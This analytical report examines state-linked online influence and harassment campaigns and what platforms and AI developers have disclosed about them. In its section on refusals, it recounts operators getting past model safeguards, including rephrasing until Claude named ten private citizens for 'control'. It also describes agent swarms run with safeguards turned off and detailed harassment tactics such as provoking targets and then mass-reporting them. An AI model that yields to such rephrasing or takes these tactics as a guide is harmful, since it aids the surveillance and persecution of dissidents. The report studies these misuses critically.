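Wang and colleagues assumed much of this conclusion, stating at the outset that they treat every interaction between two countries' state accounts as coordinated. But state accounts also follow the news and retweet popular posts, so they sometimes interact by chance. The figures in the paper add up to about 36,000 interactions between countries, or roughly three for every 10,000 tweets. Some of these may even have been hostile replies.

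Wang and colleagues also found that in ten of the thirteen countries, interactions with foreign state accounts peaked at a different time from those within the country's own operation, which they took as a sign of a separate strategy. In seven of eleven countries, posts involving foreign state accounts got more likes on average, though the difference was statistically significant in only five. Neither finding rules out coincidence, since popular topics bring together accounts from many places and also attract more likes.

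Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, added what was missing, a comparison with ordinary users. Their data covered 26 operations, together with genuine users who had discussed the same topics over the same period. For each account, they calculated how suspicious its dealings with another country's operation were by multiplying two fractions:

- the share of the account's retweets or replies that went to the other operation
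- the number of those retweets or replies divided by the number of posts the other operation had written

An account that sent 10 of its 100 retweets to an operation with 1,000 posts would score 10/100 × 10/1,000, or 0.001. If the same 10 were among 10,000 retweets, the score would be a hundred times lower, so very active accounts don't look suspicious just because they retweet everything. Pantè and colleagues also measured five kinds of similarity between accounts, such as sharing the same links or retweeting the same posts.

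Pantè and colleagues then tested whether state accounts scored higher than ordinary users. In 197 tests, they found no statistically significant evidence of coordination between countries. When they looked only at totals, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, whose operations Twitter had grouped together, seemed to have a relationship with Qatar's accounts. That relationship disappeared in the comparison with ordinary users, where the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. According to Twitter's description, as Wang and colleagues relay it, one of the Egyptian and Emirati operations had been targeting Qatar, so much of the contact may have been hostile.

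Pantè and colleagues make the stronger case, but they have not shown that governments never cooperate. Their data left out six of Wang and colleagues' thirteen countries, including Serbia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia, and had only 29 accounts for Qatar and 11 for Bangladesh. They chose ordinary users by the hashtags they had posted, which may have made the comparison group unusually similar. Governments could also agree on a message in a meeting, and their accounts would then never need to interact.

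### A few state accounts in a pile-on

Finding some state-run accounts among thousands of people abusing a journalist does not show that the state started the abuse. Operators look for busy topics, so state accounts may turn up in most large arguments. Without a comparison with other large arguments, an investigator can't tell whether their presence is unusual.

In an example with invented numbers, a state set off 20 of 100 pile-ons against government critics, and the rest began without state involvement. State accounts appear in 16 of the 20 that the state set off and in 48 of the other 80.

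| | State set it off | It began without the state | Chance that the state set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pile-ons | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| State accounts appear somewhere | 16 | 48 | 25% |
| State accounts were among the first to post | 8 | 4 | 67% |

In this example, finding state accounts in an attack raises the probability that the state started it only from 20% to 25%, because they also appear in so many of the 80 attacks it didn't start. If they had appeared in only 4 of those 80, finding them would have raised the probability to 80%. An investigator who doesn't know how common state accounts are in such attacks can't tell how much their presence proves. Finding them among the first to post is much more informative, since in this example that seldom happens unless the state started the attack.

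Posting an attack first does not prove that an account prompted the later ones, as @TEN_GOP's tweet about Linda Sarsour shows. To find out whether one post prompted another, researchers would need the platform's records of which posts each user viewed, and platforms haven't published those. Interviews with attackers would help, though people may not remember where they first saw a claim or may not want to admit that they copied it.

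### Who can still check?

Wang et al. and Pantè et al. could argue about coordination between states because Twitter had published the accounts' tweets. In June 2020, for example, Twitter disclosed that it had removed 23,750 accounts tied to China (Sebenius, 2020, *Twitter removes more than 32,000 propaganda accounts*). By 2023 it had released nine datasets on Chinese campaigns, more than any other platform. The last came out in October 2022, just before Elon Musk bought the company.

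Other companies give outsiders less to check. Google still lists what it removes, but it may disclose only that it closed eight YouTube channels linked to Russia that criticized Moldova in Romanian, as in one entry in its *TAG Bulletin* (2026). Meta still publishes its reports and shares some material with vetted researchers. TikTok and WeChat had never disclosed any Chinese government activity when The Strategist reviewed their records in 2023.

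Many of the outside researchers who checked platforms' findings have also stopped doing so. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which analysed the Pakistani and Tanzanian mass-reporting networks, published more than 70 studies of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, when Stanford wound down this work. Renée DiResta, who worked there, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) that platforms could see logins and devices, while outsiders could follow an operation across several platforms and judge whether anyone paid attention to it. The outsiders' findings did not always support the platform's description. The observatory also investigated covert operations run by contractors linked to the Pentagon, which is some evidence that it didn't look only at America's rivals.

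The US government has given up much of its own capacity to trace these operations. Congress let the authority of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, expire at the end of 2024, and the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in early 2025. The centre had funded Zhang and colleagues' study of Chinese operations. That funding is a reason to want independent checks on such research, but there may be little of it without government money.

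In August 2026, X said it had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" and identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of these had posted about AI and energy policy in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. They complained, for example, that data centres were raising household electricity bills. DiResta calls X's action its first public takedown in years.

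X said the accounts were coordinated and gave only a suspected location. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) went further and implied that the Chinese state was responsible and was making Americans angry. But the 200 accounts were 0.1% of the bot farm, and many Americans already disliked data centres.

TechSpot reported that at least two of X's example images had appeared in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), which describes ChatGPT users creating similar material that likely inauthentic accounts then posted on X. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), OpenAI believed these users were linked to a Chinese government contractor, but it could not attribute a separate group that made cartoons criticising American technology and tariff policy. Two companies with different records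 had therefore found some of the same material, which makes a Chinese operation more plausible for those images but provides little evidence about the other 199,800 accounts.

X has also told British MPs that it suspended more than 800 million accounts in a year for manipulating the platform, and that Russia was behind the most state-backed attempts, followed by Iran and China (de Wolfe, *Elon Musk's platform X suspends 800 million accounts in one year*). Without data on the accounts, outsiders can't check that ranking or find out how X decided which accounts were state-backed.

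### Is this work censorship?

Critics argue that these institutions helped the government suppress speech. Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, released documents in 2026 that she said showed the Global Engagement Center had been "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The alleged proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, a group led by the Stanford Internet Observatory that studied election rumours and reported some posts to platforms.

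The general worry behind the charge is reasonable. The First Amendment stops American officials from censoring lawful speech themselves, but they could try to get around it by passing posts to a university that then passes them to a platform. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find such a suggestion hard to ignore. Foreign propaganda also often repeats what some citizens already think, so a search for foreign accounts can wrongly target those citizens. The people who took AfD and Reform UK supporters for Russian bots in October 2026 made this kind of mistake.

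DiResta, who helped run the partnership, disputes that this happened. She says the Global Engagement Center sent 15 tips relevant to its election work, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and platforms ignored some of what it sent. She says the center didn't ask anyone to censor anything in any of the 15. DataRepublican, the influencer to whom Rogers gave the documents, called them "nothingburgers". DiResta is defending her own work, but the documents are public, so anyone can check her count.

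Fifteen tips are weak evidence of a large censorship scheme, but they leave open whether officials should send platforms or their partners tips about lawful posts at all. A 2024 US Supreme Court case also left open the related question of whether officials' contacts with platforms were lawful, because the Court found that the plaintiffs had no standing.

The charge is much weaker against the work of checking attributions. When Twitter gave researchers the posts of accounts it had already removed, they weren't asking it to remove anything, and they often concluded that an operation had reached almost nobody. Rogers herself praised X's announcement as a move towards "counterspeech and exposure". DiResta replies that the observatory and the old Twitter had been exposing operations all along. Both sides seem to want exposure, and X could provide it by publishing the posts of the 200,000 accounts.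 People who suspect that the accounts belong to ordinary Americans could then check for themselves.

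## What have AI developers seen states do with generative models?

Social media platforms usually notice an influence operation after it has started posting. AI developers may notice it earlier, because some operators use AI models to plan campaigns, draft comments and write reports for their managers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have banned accounts for this and published some of their findings.

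People tell chatbots things they would not post publicly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that some Iranian propagandists hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions, roles and locations while using Claude. Such evidence of who is in charge normally comes from leaks or police investigations.

A developer also misses a lot. Anthropic says its visibility ends once an operation goes live, after which it depends on public information and other companies' data. A developer can't see who logs in to a fake account, what officers do offline, or what operators write with a rival's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Even the prompts it sees can be ambiguous. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* puts "a meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone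 of requests that might be innocent, such as translating a text or building a website.

### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

The most detailed case involves a single ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) links the account to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement", almost the same wording that Meta used for Spamouflage in 2023. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad.

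In mid-October 2025 the user wanted help with a plan. Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The plan to discredit her had six parts:

- post and amplify negative comments about her
- criticise her stance on immigration, and complain to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents
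- create online pressure over the cost of living, using fake accounts and co-opting local internet users
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- stir up anger about American tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China
- spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia

Co-opting local users would have made part of the campaign genuine. Japanese people unhappy about prices could have complained sincerely without knowing that anyone in China wanted them to.

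ChatGPT refused to help with the plan. At the end of October the user returned with a status report to polish, which made clear that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered the same topics except Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operation had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI does not report that any influencer agreed or that ordinary Japanese users joined in. The case is therefore good evidence that somebody connected with Chinese law enforcement wanted to use local people, but no evidence that they succeeded.

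OpenAI could check part of the story because the status report mentioned a hashtag, which translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes on the planned themes. The videos that used it on one YouTube channel had at most four views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. So few people saw these posts that someone unconnected to the campaign would have been unlikely to come across the hashtag, which makes the match more convincing. The user also wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI probably found only a fraction of the posts.

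### What the status reports claimed

The user's other documents described more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing dissidents, including trolling, spreading rumours, targeting families and hacking livestreams. Several resemble tactics alleged in the US complaint against Chinese police officers.

Operators claimed to have posted abusive replies to tweets by Hui Bo, a dissident on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports against his answers. This improves on the mass reporting seen in Vietnam and Pakistan, since a moderator who opened a reported reply might find a real insult, and a platform looking for false complaints could miss the tactic. The user also said that some fake reports against dissidents included AI-generated screenshots as evidence.

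Police officers sometimes imitated hostile neighbours instead of recruiting them. According to the user, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the pictures online as if the posters were authentic.

The table separates the claims that OpenAI could match to public activity from those it could not.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI could find |
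|---|---|
| The anti-Takaichi campaign launched a set of hashtags | One of them, in small quantities, on several platforms at the right time |
| Operators made a website with personal information about more than 20 dissidents, called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | A website with exactly that name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024 |
| Operators faked the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone | A 2023 VOA report on these rumours, and an X account calling itself his funeral committee |
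| Operators linked the activist Wang Dan and two other dissidents to a sex scandal | Posts on many platforms that always named the same three people |
| False reports led X to restrict Hui Bo's account, and dozens of fake accounts copied it | A restricted account and many copies, but no proof of who reported him |
| Operators harassed one pro-Taiwan account with over 50 fake accounts and sent its owner terrorist images | Nothing that confirms the private messages or reports |
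| Officers posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their statements were illegal | Nothing public |
| 300 operators worked on these campaigns in one province, with similar teams elsewhere | Nothing that confirms the number |
| Teams in the province experimented with the AI models DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8 | Nothing that confirms it |

A match shows that an event happened, but not that the user's colleagues were responsible. Someone writing to impress a superior could take credit for a rumour that other people had spread. This is a real possibility for Jie's supposed death, which VOA had already covered, but less likely for the Takaichi hashtag. One X account also connects the hashtag campaign to the harassment of dissidents. The account posted the hashtag in November 2025, and its only earlier activity was nine replies in January 2025 to a tweet by Li Ying, known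 as Teacher Li, who runs a popular X account critical of the Chinese government.

The figure of 300 operators comes from a draft by the same user. OpenAI concludes that China has "at least hundreds of staff" working this way. That is plausible given the matches, but every staffing figure behind that estimate comes from this one account.

According to the same documents, the results were surprisingly poor. The user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. An official would have little reason to invent such a low figure, so it is easier to believe than claims that dissidents had lost followers or given up. At the end of November 2025, Hui Bo, Teacher Li and the owner of the pro-Taiwan account were all still active on X.

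None of the public posts that OpenAI matched to the user's claims appeared to come from its own models. Four of the five anti-Takaichi cartoons posted by one Pixiv account were labeled as AI-generated, so the operators were probably using another company's tools. The user mainly used ChatGPT for paperwork, such as polishing reports. If the user had done this with a local model, OpenAI might never have learned of the campaign.

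### One prompt and six tweets

Rybar is a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X whose main channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In an operation OpenAI calls "Fish Food", users linked to Rybar used ChatGPT to write batches of comments, and accounts with no declared connection to the network then posted them.

One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the difference probably had more to do with follower counts than with AI having written the text.

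Six tweets are too few to prove that. The largest account got roughly one view for every four followers and the smallest about one for every fifteen, so something besides the number of followers probably mattered too. OpenAI also didn't compare these tweets with human-written ones from the same accounts, which would help show whether AI text does better or worse. The example does show that, although anybody can generate seven tweets in a minute with a prompt, an operator who wants 150,000 views needs an account that people already follow.

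OpenAI could not establish how the text reached these accounts, some of which also posted material that ChatGPT had not written. The accounts may have belonged to Rybar's staff, paid partners or sympathisers who were glad of free content. One clue is a list of Rybar's services for clients, which a user asked ChatGPT to translate. It included what OpenAI describes as "a network of amplifiers". The same user edited a proposal for an election interference team with local agents in Africa, and sketched a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming protests. OpenAI found no sign that either plan was carried out.

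### Generated comments and real ones

Some operators have used AI to write the abuse itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a likely Chinese operation that the company named "Sneer Review". One of its targets was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. Accounts linked to the operation posted a video falsely claiming that she had appeared in a pornographic film. The operators then generated 220 short comments in English and Urdu. The TikTok version of the video showed 199 comments, so most of them probably came from the operation.

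The operators also generated dozens of comments criticising *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. They then posted an article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash.

One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not verify this. The users also drafted a performance review describing how they had set up and maintained the accounts, and the accounts' behaviour closely matched that description.

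Generated comments had much less effect where many real people were already commenting. In the same document, OpenAI describes a Philippine marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc, whose accounts praised President Bongbong Marcos and mocked Vice-President Sara Duterte, the daughter of Rodrigo Duterte. The company generated several hundred comments for one ABS-CBN news post that received about 23,000 in total. None of the comments OpenAI found received more than single-digit likes, replies or shares. OpenAI presumes the company had a client but does not say who, so the case is not evidence that the Philippine government paid for the work.

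Anthropic banned the account of a Kenyan operator who worked in a similar way. The operator had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets praising an energy minister or attacking the opposition, with instructions to make them look spontaneous, and used the same method to advertise shops. Anthropic found no government involvement. It rated the operation Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

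Private groups can also buy this kind of crowd. In 2025, ChatGPT users in several countries, including one user connected to a for-hire operation in Pakistan, wrote comments defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some comments appeared under *Rolling Stone Argentina*'s posts about music and attacked the magazine, which had reported on him. OpenAI did not name a state sponsor.

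### Getting real people to help

Several operators tried to get real people to do part of the work, often without telling them who was behind it.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the group that campaigned against American data centres, probably as a contractor for Chinese provincial governments, also targeted Chinese dissidents. Its staff asked ChatGPT for short insults about Teacher Li, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about America's failures on YouTube. OpenAI says this tactic appears to be new. If it had worked, the former officer would have criticised the United States sincerely, and his viewers would have had no reason to suspect the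 Chinese state.

The contractor's comments on data centres linked to genuine news stories. Most of the posts that OpenAI found on X received little or no response, so the operators drew on the American debate much more than they influenced it.

Iranian institutions made more use of activists. Anthropic banned three accounts, each belonging to someone working for or on behalf of a different state propaganda body. One was connected to a "command room" in a seminary in Mashhad, which ran a project called Manjanegh ("Catapult"). Dozens of activists in several provinces repackaged the Iranian security services' public reporting under personas with no visible link to the services. The network then paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, some tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

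This resembles the Polish case, where officials supplied information and an outsider published it, except that the Iranian material was already public and the main aim was to hide its source. Anthropic doesn't say whether the activists were volunteers or employees, or whether they used Claude themselves. The banned accounts used Claude for planning, such as operating manuals and schedules for amplifying posts.

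The best description of this strategy came from the user of another of the three accounts, who worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization and wrote that the role of Iran's cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director" of state-backed stories. The remark concerns officials posted abroad, not the Mashhad activists, but in both cases the state chooses the story and others tell it. Some of the content attacked the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority, and users of the Iranian accounts also built databases of opposition figures. Anthropic saw Revolutionary Guard-aligned channels sharing the material, but does not report how many ordinary Iranians repeated it.

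In the UAE case, Anthropic linked a Claude user with high confidence to UAE government officials. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-wrote testimony about Sudan for two real, named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech mentioned the UAE. Anthropic says in its case study that it cannot confirm the testimony reached its audience, but in its summary of trends it refers to testimony "delivered" in a live session. The more cautious account in the case study is safer to rely on.

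In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that reached further than any of these. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category Five. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), Russian operatives ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These researchers seem to have produced much of the centre's published work without AI.

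*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) explains that the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and that those reports exposed campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. They also used it to make fake leaked documents. The operation with the widest reach relied heavily on people working in good faith, and used AI more for administration than for posting. It wasn't a harassment campaign, so it provides little evidence about how well AI-written abuse works.

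An Iranian operation described in the same October disclosure invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reports that the operation also posted AI-generated comments portraying Iran as a victim resisting pressure. These comments promoted Iran's position rather than targeting particular critics.

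### Choosing whom to attack

Governments also use AI to decide whom to watch, which can give them a list of targets for a harassment campaign. Anthropic describes this work as surveillance and covers it separately from influence operations. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and picked 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A Chinese municipal cyber police unit used Claude to write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents and tracked a prominent dissident account abroad. The accounts monitored in this group of operations included Teacher Li's.

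A Claude user who was watching journalists in the Uyghur diaspora planned a harassment campaign against them, especially those at the *Uyghur Post*, that would combine mass reporting with amplification by bots. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the user was probably a contractor for Chinese state security, and it doesn't report that the campaign took place. The plan relied on bots, whereas Vietnam's Force 47 groups had used thousands of members.

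AI makes the biggest difference to this stage when there are many posts or they are in a language the officials don't read. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once needed several teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant, a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. In the cases from Ecuador and Vietnam, by contrast, presidents or volunteers chose critics they had already noticed. A government that can read everything may find critics who are much less well known and have fewer people to defend them.

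### What refusals achieved

In the published cases, a model's refusal rarely stopped an operation. The Takaichi campaign went ahead with other tools. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator turned to stories based on anonymous sources. Anthropic reports that a Turkish company running fake accounts in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording.

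Claude at first declined to write a report on "stability maintenance", a Chinese term for suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Anthropic admits that in another case Claude complied over many sessions and no one intervened.

These cases probably make refusals look less useful than they are, because a user who gives up after one refusal leaves little to investigate and developers will mostly hear about those who persist. Refusals can also force operators to use worse tools or spend more time, but neither company has measured this.

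### How much weight the developers' evidence can bear

Both companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel rather than typical. Of its nine influence operations, it linked four to the Russian, Iranian or Emirati states and two to commercial firms. Two more promoted Bangladeshi and Iranian opposition movements, and it identified no sponsor for the Kenyan operation. As with takedown reports, these proportions can't show how often states are responsible.

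Operators' choice of model also biases the developers' reports. OpenAI and Anthropic block access from China, so the Chinese cases involve people who got around the block instead of using a Chinese model. Cautious operators and those with good local models are probably missing from the reports.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. The companies publish screenshots and lists of accounts, but rarely full prompts or the technical data behind an attribution. Both companies have reasons to show that their safeguards work, and the network in OpenAI's June 2026 case also targeted OpenAI itself. In 2024, Josh Goldstein, who studies AI and influence operations at Georgetown University, warned people not to "over-index" on an OpenAI report, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*.

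Companies and outside investigators can find some of what the others miss by sharing leads. Anthropic found the Kenyan account through a tip from OpenAI, and the operator in the Central African Republic through the investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI found a Russian operation in Africa through a lead from Meta, which could see the Facebook Pages. Sharing leads makes the findings more reliable, but it can't reveal an operation that used only a local model.

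### Who did which task

The table maps the main cases to the six tasks in an attack. "People" means the developer described human operators making the choice. None of the cases shows AI protecting attackers from punishment, which depends on police, courts and platforms.

| Case | Choosing the target | Making the material | Spreading it | Posting the abuse | Protecting the attackers | Hiding the sponsor |
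|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: "cyber special operations" | People, with AI profiling (claimed) | Staff and local AI models (claimed) | Staff with fake accounts; influencers asked to help | Staff with fake accounts | Not described, but the operators were linked to the police | Fake accounts and false identities |
| China: "Sneer Review" | People | AI wrote the comments | Fake accounts | AI text on fake accounts | Not reported | Fake accounts; AI helped create two Pages |
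| China: data centres and Teacher Li | People at a contractor | AI, which refused the insults | Fake accounts; a real YouTuber urged to help | Attempted; result unknown | Not reported | Invented American and immigrant personas |
| China: Uyghur journalists | People | AI helped plan the campaign | Bots, in the plan | Mass reporting, in the plan | Not reported | Not described |
| Russia: "Fish Food" | People | AI wrote many of the posts | Accounts that already had followers | Not reported | Not reported | Accounts with no declared link to Rybar |
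| Russia: Latin American front | People | Researchers who were unaware of the sponsor; AI for fake leaks | News outlets, according to the operators | Not reported | Not reported | A fake think tank run through an invented person |
| Iran: three propaganda bodies | People, with databases built using AI | Activists and AI | Paid promotion on more than 100 channels | One attack on a news outlet; authors unclear | Not reported | Personas and AI text presented as independent |
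| UAE: Sudan campaign | People, with AI-written profiles | AI, including testimony for real speakers | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Not reported | Not reported | A copied NGO and testimony that left out the UAE |

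## Does generative AI replace the volunteers?

Governments use volunteers because volunteers have numbers, local knowledge, accounts with real followers and genuine anger. Generative AI could make some of these advantages unnecessary. Officials might *replace* volunteers with fake people convincing enough to do the same work. They might *equip* volunteers with replies, images and fake videos. Or they might use AI mostly for *office work*, such as planning, translating and reporting to superiors, while volunteers continue to post the abuse.

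The published cases best support the office-work explanation. Generative AI could more plausibly replace volunteers when a government wants to frighten one person than when it wants to persuade many.

### Can fake people persuade?

The most ambitious way to replace the volunteers is with an *AI swarm*. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. By this definition, the agents also adjust to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work on several platforms. Older bot networks were often easy to spot because they posted the same text at the same time, whereas a swarm could give each persona its own slang and posting schedule. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist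 whom Duterte's supporters attacked, is one of the paper's 22 authors. The paper is mostly a forecast, and it presents the harms as depending on how platforms and governments act.

Part of the forecast has come true. Frenkel, Tan and Volz of The New York Times report in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (2026) that Iran, China and groups in Israel built agents on freely downloadable Chinese models, mostly with the safeguards turned off. Hundreds of these agents opened their own accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. The sources, anonymous US officials and security researchers, called the campaigns crude. Agents can therefore run a campaign from end to end, but the report offers little evidence that anyone mistook the agents for a crowd of real people.

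Simulations can't settle that question either. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes software that runs influence campaigns on a simulated platform with up to 100,000 agents and records who saw what. The agents' beliefs changed, but the experimenters had set the rules for how they could change. The software may help people test ways of detecting swarms, but it can't show how real readers would react.

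Experiments show that AI can argue well. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent ended up closer to its side were about 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. Later that year Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on about 77,000 people in Britain and found that personal details mattered less. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

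The closest thing to a field test of AI personas took place on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers connected with the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. They reported in a draft that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones did. The researchers agreed not to publish after the forum's moderators protested, so the result is less secure than the other two. The forum's users had also invited argument, which is unusual online.

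All three experiments already had readers, but an influence operation first has to get its posts in front of people, and AI helps much less with that. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from the IRA's 2016 operation, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Ben Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, told Michigan Public in 2024 that AI let operators produce more and translate better but did not solve distribution. According to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), the operators of "Sneer Review", the Chinese operation that attacked a Taiwanese game, tried to get around this by having ChatGPT write both a post and the replies to it. This can make a thread look busy, but the operator's own accounts may be the only participants.

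*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) points to a similar conclusion. It compared a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after the site adopted AI tools. Afterwards, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

Language is another limit. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, describes swarms as plausible in the near future but suggests that gaps in training data may hold back fully automated campaigns in some languages. In those languages, a government would still need local people to write its posts, or at least correct them.

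Some writing about AI personas goes beyond the evidence. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) discusses GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system builds fake personas, and cites an internal dossier showing that the system had targeted 117 members of the US Congress. The article adds that the accounts "listened, learned, and persuaded". The dossier shows whom the company was interested in, but showing persuasion would require evidence that a member of Congress or a voter changed their mind.

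### Frightening one person

A government that wants to persuade voters needs thousands of them to see and believe a post, but a harasser can reach a journalist as well from an account with no followers as from a famous one, because platforms notify people of replies.

AI removes the work of writing the abuse. At the height of the attacks on them, Maria Ressa and Rappler received about 90 hate messages an hour. A full day at that rate would be 2,160 messages, which a language model could write in minutes, each worded differently. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to also adapt to the target's answers, so that the attack looks spontaneous. They warn that the target may have left public life before anyone discovers that the critics were fake.

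Accounts are the scarcer resource, but they are still plentiful. The bot farm that X described in August 2026, which Nitzberg reported on, had about 200,000, so it could send one journalist that many insults using each account only once. Platforms can block many of these messages, and users can mute accounts that are new or that they don't follow. These defenses make fake crowds less effective but not useless, because a journalist who mutes strangers also loses touch with sources and readers.

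A threat is still more frightening if somebody could carry it out, and fake accounts cannot do so offline. The ChatGPT user who described China's "cyber special operations" repeatedly stressed the value of combining online and offline pressure. OpenAI recounts claims that officers might make false accusations to a suspect's landlord or employer, or put up posters in a critic's home town, and that police arrested and interrogated a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet.

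The experiments described above measured persuasion, not fear. Researchers could not ethically send many AI-written threats to a random half of a group of journalists to see how many gave up reporting. They would have to rely on real attacks and ask the targets who they believed was behind them. A journalist who thinks the abuse comes from bots may find it easier to ignore, or may worry more because someone has paid for it.

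### Does AI equip the supporters?

Supporters don't need a government to give them AI tools, because anyone can get them. In the campaign against Julia Mengolini in Argentina, President Milei's supporters circulated AI-made sexual images, and people close to the president shared an AI-made video. Whoever made that material, the officials helped spread it to their own audience. This division of work may be typical. Volunteers can make most of what they want with cheap tools, while the state can still add a president's followers, a leaked file or a promise not to prosecute.

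In 2025 Canada's foreign ministry reported that Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation, had used sexual deepfakes against a Chinese-Canadian critic. Fake accounts posted the images, so AI was helping the operation's own accounts, and volunteers seem to have played little part. Deepfakes can do harm without convincing many people, because the target cannot know which relatives, colleagues or employers have seen them.

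Iran has come closer to equipping sympathisers. Explosive Media, which makes AI-generated videos in the style of Lego, presents itself as independent and student-run. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) reports that a representative of the group told the BBC that the Iranian regime was a "customer". The group says AI lets it produce a two-minute video in about 24 hours. Outlets controlled by the Revolutionary Guard reposted the videos almost immediately. Recorded Future thinks the state very likely co-opts or contracts with groups like this, though it found no evidence that the state makes the videos itself.

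The relationship resembles the one between officials and nationalist influencers in China, but it also involves payment. The cartoon videos mock Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, who are unlikely to be silenced by them. A similar group could make videos about an exiled journalist, but the videos in the Recorded Future study are better evidence about propaganda than about harassment.

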